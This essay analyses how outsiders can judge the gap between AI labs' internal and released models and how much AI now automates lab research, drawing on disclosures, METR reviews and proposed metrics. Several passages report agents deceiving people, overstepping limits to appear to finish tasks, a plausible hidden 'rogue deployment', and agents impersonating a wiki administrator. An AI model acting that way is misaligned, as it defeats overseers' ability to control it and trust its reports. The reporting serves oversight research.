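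A published proof shows that a lab had the model by the publication date, but the lab decides when to announce and may have been using the model for months. A proof also reflects how much computing power the lab spent, so some of what looks like a better model may be the result of more computing power. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares one research run on an unreleased Anthropic model with the best consumer plan, which costs $200 a month. The run produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, roughly ten times what a customer could get in that time by using the plan fully.

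Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, when Google had opened the model only to selected users. Outside testers could therefore measure the model before most customers could buy it, but their result doesn't show how long Google's own staff had been using it.

| Model | In use inside the company | How outsiders learned of it | Holdback |
|---|---|---|---|
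| Claude Mythos Preview | from 24 February | leak, then system card | 6 weeks to partners, 3.5 months to general release of a similar model |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | by 15 July | risk report | no release planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | probably by 7 August | company statement to the press | probably 4 weeks or more |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | by 8 September | proof | unknown |
| OpenAI's model behind the 722 manuscripts (possibly the same one) | by 6 October | proofs | at least 7 weeks |
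| Gemini 4 Carbon | by 28 October | outside test | unknown |
| Research version of Claude | by 20 November | proof | unknown |

Mythos Preview is the only model in the table with firm dates for both the start and end of its holdback. Most of the others have only a latest possible date for first internal use, so their holdbacks could be much longer than the table shows. The table also includes only models that companies chose to mention or failed to keep secret. A lab has little reason to announce an internal model if the model is unremarkable or if the lab wants to hide a large lead.

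### What METR saw inside four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, the outside group METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies also gave METR non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

The summary of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives no figure for how far unreleased models were ahead of public ones, but it does describe what they could do. Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. Where progress was easy to check, they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. In one test, they had to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a sense of what an adversary would do.

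METR drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. It found that agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to finish them. High scores for an internal model therefore need checking, even when the tester has full access to the model.

METR judged that internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company. Together with the weakness in strategic judgement, this is evidence against a very large hidden gap in early 2026. None of the four companies seems to have had a system that could run its research without people. However, this evidence is now old, since METR's assessment covered February and March, before Astra's release and the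 mathematical results.

### Will the internal gap grow?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the capability gap between released and unreleased models will grow. His first reason, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), is that when models improve faster, the same release delay leaves a larger gap, just as the same lag leaves a follower further behind the leader. This part of his argument doesn't require labs to hold models back longer than they do now.

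But Patel expects the delays to lengthen too, because releasing a model will have more drawbacks and fewer benefits for the leading lab. A public release needs filters against misuse, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, and work by lawyers and press officers. It also needs extra training in skills that customers want but AI research doesn't require, such as making slides. All of this takes effort away from building the next model. Patel adds that if each release threatens another group of workers' jobs, companies may fear a backlash from the public or the government, and may prefer to keep improving their models in private.

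The closer a lab thinks it is to superintelligence, the less it benefits from releasing its current models. A company that believes it can reach superintelligence first will expect to earn far more from that than from selling somewhat more of what it has now. To counter this, Patel proposes barring labs from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

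Liberty raises a related possibility, that the private lead could sustain itself. If each unreleased model helps build the next one before rivals catch up with the last, releasing a model doesn't close the gap. A rival that rents the leader's public models is always working with an older generation, and Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. But Liberty acknowledges that Astra, the best example, may have arrived too late to help build the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Methods also spread much faster between AI labs than between chip manufacturers, which makes a lasting private lead less likely.

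Safety concerns may lead labs to hold models back longer, even if no lab is trying to win a race. In November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates about reserving future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. According to these sources, the unreleased models are "far more powerful" than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests.

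The report has so many sources that it is hard to dismiss as one employee's alarm. It is much less useful for measuring the gap, because the sources are anonymous and "far more powerful" can't be converted into months. Parekh points out that people inside the labs also use far more computing power than customers do, which affects how capable the models seem to them.

The companies did not dispute the general picture. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the essay on pacing that Patel was answering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in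 training the next model. Pausing releases widens the gap between internal and released models, while delaying training slows its growth.

The main reason for labs to release their best models is money. Some of Mills' sources feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which only makes sense if releasing the models is still profitable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how, in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast. That same week, Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models to answer customers' complaints about cost, data sharing and needless refusals. Labs also need revenue to pay for the computing power that trains the next model, so a lab that stopped selling its best models could slow its own research.

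Patel's argument applies to a lab far enough ahead to choose when it releases. Competition matters most when the leaders are close, because if a rival already sells a model that is just as good, holding one back protects very little and loses customers. Recruiting may also push labs to release, since researchers elsewhere can judge a lab only by what it shows them, though a famous proof might impress them just as much without a release.

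Frequent releases also limit the gap between internal and public models. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later in September, and with GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Anthropic first described Mythos as too dangerous for the general public, but released a model of that class within four months of first using one. So far, commercial pressure has led labs to release strong models within months. The models they kept internal were built for research, such as Model 2 and the systems behind the proofs. The gap is likely to grow first for research models, because a lab can benefit from them without selling them.

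How much the gap between released and unreleased models grows may depend on whether labs can earn money from their best models without opening them to everyone. Mills describes an idea under discussion in which companies would keep their strongest models internal and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science or mathematics. Labs would still earn much of the revenue that now gives them a reason to release models. Independent testers might lose direct access to the strongest models, and public estimates of the lead between labs would then be based only on the older models they could still test.

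## What can be inferred from what the companies say?

Outsiders rely mostly on the lab itself to learn when it first used a model and how much of its research AI now does. How much to believe a statement depends on how likely the company would have been to make it if it were false. A claim that any lab would make regardless of the facts is almost no evidence. A claim deserves more weight if it would be illegal to make falsely or if it embarrasses the company.

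### Who answers for a false statement

The table compares the main places where companies describe their own research. The middle column refers to US law.

| Statement | Who is liable if it is false | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing post | The company, but vague praise is hard to prove false | Failures, and the conditions behind a good result |
| Staff remark | Usually nobody | Work on other teams, and anything confidential |
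| System card | The company, for claims about catastrophic risk | Unreleased models and training methods |
| Risk report | The company, for claims about catastrophic risk | Events after the cut-off date, and redacted figures |
| Securities filing | The company, its directors and the banks selling the shares | Methods and raw data |

Securities filings carry the most legal risk for the company. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, as Anthropic did on 26 October 2026. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over an untrue statement of an important fact or a misleading omission, without proving that the company meant to deceive. But no regulator vouches for the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy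 or adequacy of this prospectus", and that the information may still change.

Listing a danger among its risk factors also helps protect a company if shareholders later sue, so a warning that something "may" happen proves little. A statement that it has happened is stronger evidence. US courts have found it misleading to describe something as a mere possibility when it has already occurred, which gives companies a reason to keep their warnings up to date.

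Labs publish system cards to describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report covers a company's models together, including some it has not released, and Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). California's frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could cover a wide range of claims about how much AI speeds up research, because there is no agreed way to measure the speedup.

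Some system cards include a summary by an outside evaluator, but these summaries are less independent than they look. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, but most of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

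### Reasons to exaggerate, play down and hide

A company that is raising money or hiring wants to look as if it is pulling ahead. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing is to "close the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to. Investors who accept that plan will welcome any sign that AI is speeding up the company's research.

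Companies also have a reason to play down the same sign, because regulators may respond to it with restrictions. A company's own safety policy can give it a similar reason if crossing a threshold brings new duties. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks the filing plays up self-improving AI by presenting it as central to the business, but plays down the dangers by mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly and treating most problems of controlling AI as ordinary engineering.

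Rivals are the third audience, and Anthropic cited them as its reason for redacting METR's assessment. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, also defended the redactions on commercial grounds, but conceded that they made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify. Brinsa (2026) quotes him in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* as saying that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". The argument for secrecy is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could make the same argument.

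These incentives don't cancel out neatly, and no fixed adjustment can correct for them, but they help identify the most believable statements, which are the ones that hurt the company with every audience. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent this. Such admissions make the rest of a report somewhat more credible, though thezvi's praise for this report's candour assumed that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

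### Why silence proves little

Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a lab has automated a large part of its research. If a lab that had done so would announce it 30% of the time, then hearing nothing lowers the chance only to 41%:

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) = 0.41

If such a lab would announce it 90% of the time, silence would lower the chance to 9%. How much we can learn from silence therefore depends on how likely the company was to speak. Events in 2026 suggest that companies often wait. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. By 26 May they were impersonating one of its administrators. The public heard about it only in early September, and Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known for many months.

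Companies also disclose things in places where few people look. In November, Anthropic determined that it had met one of its own safety thresholds and disclosed this in an amended securities filing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anyone who followed only those pages would have assumed that nothing had changed.

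Silence is better evidence when outsiders are expecting something to be published. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's review of its February risk report, but it let METR say publicly that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. Anthropic could also veto METR's later review of the section on misaligned AI in its August report. Anthropic made no redactions, and Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the publication process changed none of their conclusions.

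### One threshold in five documents

Anthropic's statements about a single threshold show how much the wording can vary from one document to another. The threshold comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other concerns the pace of progress:

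acceleration = progress in a year ÷ progress in a year at the baseline pace

The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so one year would have to bring the progress that normally takes two. Anthropic compares the current pace with two baselines: the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or compute, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so the company can meet the threshold based on a forecast.

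An earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. The current policy uses the first meaning, which sets a much higher threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to estimate that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double. Under the second meaning, Anthropic would have reached the threshold much earlier.

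In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

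The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.3, so readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording is what we would expect from a company that wanted to seem safely below its threshold, but it could also reflect honest doubt about a number that Anthropic suspected was too high.

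METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in use on 15 July, when the report's coverage ended, posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Between August and November, Anthropic also gave a lower bound of 1.5 for the speedup in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If both statements measured the same thing and the pace had not changed between them, a reader in late September could have narrowed the figure to between 1.5 and 2.

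The securities filing then went through three versions in fifteen days. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. The amendment also said that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight, even if that became technically possible, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*.

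On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in a filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also removed the sentence about not having designated any current model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". That judgment is compatible with the filing, which concerns the company's progress as a whole rather than a single model.

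The November determination is the strongest of these statements. Anthropic made it in a document that exposes the company to lawsuits, and "have met" is much harder to explain away later than "may imminently meet". The determination also commits Anthropic to more work, and its plans for this stage include recording critical AI development activity and using AI to watch for misconduct by staff and AI systems. The extra work is limited, however, because the policy's most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

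Outsiders still can't check the forecast behind the determination. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation or see the redacted evidence, had concluded four days earlier that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold already. We can reasonably infer that Anthropic's research is accelerating at close to the rate in its policy, or that the company expects it to be soon, but the filing alone does not show which.

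### Why staff are poor judges of their own speed

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a survey as its main evidence on full automation. Most of the company's tests of whether a model could work on its own had saturated, so it asked 16 staff members about Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

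The lowest answer on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as one who thought it was 49%. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. METR also thought the framing might have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

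Five of the 16 participants at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it received only summaries of them. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one did not answer.

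METR still agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion, but its survey was not good enough to support it.

Staff estimates of their own productivity have a different problem. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October 2026, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but none of them had done the same work without AI to see how long it would take. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Its own estimate was that the company was progressing at about twice the earlier rate, which need not contradict the polls because a company's pace of progress is a different quantity from how fast its staff work.

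People have to imagine that comparison, and they are bad at it. They remember code appearing in seconds more easily than the time they spent writing instructions, waiting and correcting mistakes. AI also changes which tasks people attempt. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. If someone runs ten experiments in the time one used to take, but would have skipped nine of them before, "ten times faster" overstates the gain.

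METR measured the error in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought afterwards that AI had cut the time their tasks took by about 20%, but it had increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It also came from developers who knew their projects very well. But their misjudgment is still a reason for caution, because they were wrong even about whether AI was helping. Nobody knows whether people have become better at judging this as the tools have improved.

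METR ran a second trial, starting in August 2025, to find out how much had changed. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR (2026) published these results in February and warned that they were an unreliable guide to the real effect.

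The trial had lost much of its control group. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. AI probably helps most with the people and tasks that were missing, so the trial likely underestimated the speedup. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away.

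The time records also became less reliable because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, but then even more people might refuse to join. A lab would face the same difficulty if it tried to test its staff's claim to be 12 times faster, and the test would slow down its own research.

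### Leaks and insiders

A leak can reveal something before the company announces it, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview in March. But a leaked document's reliability depends on why it was written. The Mythos files were draft blog posts, so they were written as marketing. A leaked training log or internal forecast would be much better evidence.

Insiders can describe work that a company never discloses, but they see only part of it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the company's speedup came from AI, so a single employee's account could mislead even if it were honest. Employees who speak to outsiders may also be more worried than their colleagues, who may stay quiet to protect their jobs or the value of their shares.

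Insiders were nevertheless right about the direction of change in 2026. Mowshowitz points out that people at the labs were warning loudly about rapid acceleration well before METR published its findings in November. Some well-informed outsiders had expected much less. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a good reason to take insiders' warnings seriously, though they were too general to show how large the speedup would be.

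How freely insiders can talk is in dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

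The accounts may be partly compatible. A company can have a real policy on sensitive information, and a researcher can break it while doing what they believe the job requires. Without seeing the messages and the policy, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied it fairly. The dispute also isn't evidence of how fast OpenAI's research is moving.

In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, we should infer even less from the silence of OpenAI's staff. Anthropic publishes a policy that sets out how staff can report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and bans retaliation. An employee who believed the company had crossed a threshold without declaring it could object formally, but outsiders might never hear of the complaint.

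## Which signals would separate automated research from ordinary scaling?

A lab may be improving faster because AI is doing its research, but four other causes could produce much the same trend in benchmark scores. Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. To identify the cause, we need signals that would differ depending on which one is at work.

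### Five explanations for a faster lab

In ordinary scaling, the lab may have more training compute, so it trains its next model on a larger cluster, or for longer, with methods it already had. Or it may have more experiment compute or more staff, so people test more ideas and find improvements sooner.

A lab can also speed up progress by finding a one-off new method. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Someone watching only the ECI could have mistaken this acceleration for the start of automated research.

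Tuning a model to benchmarks raises its scores without improving its other abilities as much. The remaining explanation is automated research, in which AI agents propose, run and interpret experiments, and the same people and machines produce improvements faster.

These explanations can overlap. If an agent discovers a better training method, the lab has a new method and AI has done the research. The important quantity is then how long people would have needed to find the method without AI. As a rough guide, Toner and colleagues suggest the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

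A single new method and automated research also produce different patterns of gains over time, but the difference takes years to show. Suppose a lab's software improvements normally make its training compute go twice as far each year. In the second year it finds a method that triples the usual gain, then returns to its old pace, so its yearly gains are 2, 6 and 2 times. At a second lab, AI takes over more of the research each year, and the gains are 2, 3 and 4.5 times. After two years, the first lab's total gain is double the second's (12 times against 6). After three years the totals are close (24 against 27), and only the yearly figures show that the first lab is back to its usual pace while the second is still accelerating.

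### What each explanation predicts

Most of the signals below come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) or from Toner and colleagues' workshop. The predictions assume that only one thing changes at the lab.

| Signal | More training compute | More experiment compute or staff | One-off new method | Tuning to benchmarks | AI does the research | When it appears | Who can see it | How a lab could fake it |
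|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share of research spending | Rises | Rises with compute, falls with staff | Little change | Little change | Rises | Late, with the accounts | Lab; investors in part | Book customers' computing as research |
| Output rises, headcount does not | Yes | Yes with compute, no with staff | Yes | Yes, on known tests | Yes | Late | Anyone, roughly | Use contractors; count low-value output |
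| Compute used by internal agents | Little change | Rises only if new staff use agents | Little change, unless the method needs generated data | Little change | Rises sharply | Early | Lab | Run agents on pointless work; relabel data generation |
| Experiments per researcher | Little change | Rises with compute, not with staff | May rise briefly | May rise | Rises | Early | Lab | Split one experiment into many |
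| Capability at fixed training compute | Little change | Rises somewhat faster | Jumps once, then returns to the old pace | Rises on known tests only | Rises faster and faster | After the next model | Lab; outsiders if they know the compute | Understate the compute; pick favourable tests |
| How researchers spend their time | More on large runs | Little change | More on the new method | More on tests | Less on doing the work, more on directing and checking AI | Early | Lab and its staff | Choose flattering categories |
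| Share of research decisions made by AI | No change | No change | No change | No change | Rises | Fairly late for major decisions | Lab | Count trivial decisions, or have people rubber-stamp AI's choices |
| Hiring | More infrastructure staff | Rises with staff | More specialists in the method | Little change | Fewer junior engineers, perhaps more scientists | Late | Anyone, from job adverts and profiles | Advertise jobs it won't fill; blame AI for layoffs |
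| Publication and release frequency | May rise | May rise | May rise | May rise | May rise, or fall if the lab turns secretive | Any time | Anyone | Split one release into several |

The capital share is among the easiest of these to calculate:

capital share = compute costs of R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

A lab that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on everything else in R&D has a capital share of 75%. If the computing bill triples, the share rises to 90%, whether the lab is paying for agents that take over some of the work or training a bigger model with no agent doing any research. The share can also fall while automation grows. If computing prices halve and the lab buys 50% more for its agents, the bill drops to $4.5 billion and the share to 69%.

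If a lab's output rises while its headcount stays flat, hiring doesn't explain the increase, but a bigger cluster, a new method or a well-chosen benchmark still could. The amount of code written is a poor measure of output because AI lets people generate a lot of low-value code with little effort, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out.

Hiring is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each researcher more productive. A lab could then hire more researchers while AI does more of the research. Toner and colleagues mention a more specific sign, a company laying off junior engineers and hiring research scientists instead. But they warn that if AI takes over the work quickly, it could sideline people before the company's staffing changes.

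The compute that internal agents use is more informative, because a bigger training run doesn't need thousands of agents. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal agents' compute with the compute that customers use, to separate automation from the company's growth. If both double, the company has probably just grown. If the agents' compute quadruples while customers' compute doubles, the company is relying more on agents.

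It is hard to decide which computing counts as automated research. An employee of a frontier company told Toner and colleagues' workshop about using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built. A lab could classify that computing under agents or under training data. Reinforcement learning makes the two harder to separate, because a model in training attempts huge numbers of tasks, which looks much like an agent at work on a computing bill. Chan and colleagues propose software that labels each job on the cluster and each agent's logs by purpose. Two labs' figures would be comparable only if both labs used the same labels.

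The number of experiments per researcher can rise because of agents or because the lab has more compute for experiments, which is why OpenAI's record in August 2026 was ambiguous. Dividing the number of experiments by the compute they used would help. If a researcher runs twice as many experiments on twice as much compute, AI has not helped the researcher use compute more efficiently. But a lab can also raise this ratio by running smaller experiments from which it learns less.

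To measure how researchers spend their time, Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what is on a researcher's screen. The lab would report the average and median share of time spent on each activity. Chan and colleagues would consider it strong evidence of automation if researchers moved from writing code and running experiments to instructing AI and reviewing its output. A change in the company's priorities could also affect how researchers spend their time, and the software would miss anything they work out away from the computer. Still, none of the other four explanations would account for researchers spending their days checking agents' work.

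The share of decisions made by AI is the only signal in the table that none of the other explanations would change. Chan and colleagues propose surveying staff whenever a lab makes a major decision, such as launching a training run or dividing compute among teams. Staff would say whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. Their answers would be subjective, and they might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. A list of what agents may do without human approval would be more objective, but it would understate AI's role if people approved everything an agent proposed without reading it.

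A high share of research decisions made by AI is evidence of automation but not of acceleration. A lab could hand many decisions to AI and learn more slowly if the AI chooses experiments badly. To find out whether research has sped up, we also need to measure results.

### Capability at fixed training compute

The best measure of results is how much capability a lab gets from a fixed amount of training compute, which rises with its compute multiplier. Buying more training compute should not change this figure, nor should tuning to old benchmarks if the lab uses new tests. Toner and colleagues rank such measurements among the most valuable indicators and the most feasible to collect now.

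The effects of more training compute and better methods are hard to separate, because some methods help more at larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 calculations, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab that scaled up its training could therefore seem to have improved its methods fourfold without inventing anything. To avoid this error, it would have to retrain old and new designs at several sizes, using compute that could go toward its next model.

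Labs have recently begun to publish a related measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI published its trend in November 2026, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's curve on 4 December, as described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so practising for tests at that later stage can't improve it. But it also doesn't capture anything a lab gains from reinforcement learning, including most of the change that reasoning models brought.

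Outsiders also can't tell from a curve of loss over time whether the lab improved its methods or bought more compute. They would need to know the training compute behind each point. According to Chan and colleagues, many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pretraining compute in 2024.

Release frequency is much easier to observe but much less useful. Segreto, in *The Release Clock*, argues that the most recent halving of the time between releases happened partly because labs began to ship smaller updates instead of saving everything for one annual flagship. That change doesn't show who did the research. A lab that had automated its research might release and publish less to keep its methods from rivals, so neither a rise nor a fall in frequency would count against any of the explanations.

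### Which measurements need the company's data

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics, and outsiders can begin to measure six of them. Anyone with access to a released model can test it on AI research tasks, compare it with people and with teams of people and AI, and test it for misaligned behaviour. Outsiders can also estimate improvements in compute efficiency from existing data. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent groups estimate the number of researchers and the distribution of compute from public sources, such as LinkedIn profiles and spending figures. These estimates would be rough, and spending figures can't show in detail what the compute is for.

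The other eight signals require data from the lab. Only the lab can report the capital share exactly, track its researchers' time, record what agents may do without approval, or survey its staff about productivity and about AI's part in major decisions. The rest concern oversight, including how often AI's work contains defects, how often AI tries to subvert research, and whether the lab's safeguards would catch such attempts.

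The sensitivity of the information and the difficulty of checking it are usually bigger obstacles than cost. Labs probably already track their compute closely to control spending and plan their data centres, and Chan and colleagues consider it fairly feasible for labs to report how they use this compute. But they rate the information as highly sensitive because it would show rivals how much compute a lab has and how productively the lab uses it. They suggest that governments could collect it confidentially. Even then, a lab that feared intervention could understate its automation, and outsiders would find this hard to check.

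Many of the fourteen metrics also record automation only after it has happened. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, since a model must be able to do a task before a lab can rely on it, but they leave out much of what makes real research difficult.

### Counting the tasks AI has taken over

Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks offers a more direct way to track automation. It is modeled on O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. O*NET's closest entry to a frontier researcher includes tasks as vague as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI instead divides the work into six categories that follow the research cycle, then into subcategories and more than sixty tasks. It generally split a task whenever AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. One category,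 running things, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large clusters working, and keeping models available to users.

Researchers could use a list of AI research tasks to sort a lab's AI usage logs, or to ask staff how much AI helps with each task. The list would make a rise in a benchmark score easier to interpret, because it would show which parts of the job the benchmark covers. It would also help distinguish automation from other causes of higher scores, since more training compute or a new method can raise a model's scores without moving any task from people to AI.

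Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and expects others to correct the list. A more basic problem is that AI might not do research the way people do. People write memos to summarise their findings for colleagues, for example, but AI systems may share what they know in other ways. A lab could then automate its research while several tasks on the list remained undone.

An average across tasks can also hide the change that matters most. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could do nearly all of the research while one task left to humans, such as setting the overall direction, still limited the pace. With sixty equally weighted tasks, automating the last one would raise the automated share only from 98% to 100%, even though progress might accelerate dramatically.

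In September 2026, Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale to describe its own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of this R&D. According to 杨, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, that was the figure for August, up from below 1% in February. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

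A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is good evidence of automation, because none of the other explanations requires Claude to lead any research. It doesn't show that research became 26 times more automated, because the scale moves in steps. If Claude was already just short of leading many similar tasks in February, a modest improvement could have let it lead all of them at once. Anthropic also rated itself, and its business plan depends on self-improving AI.

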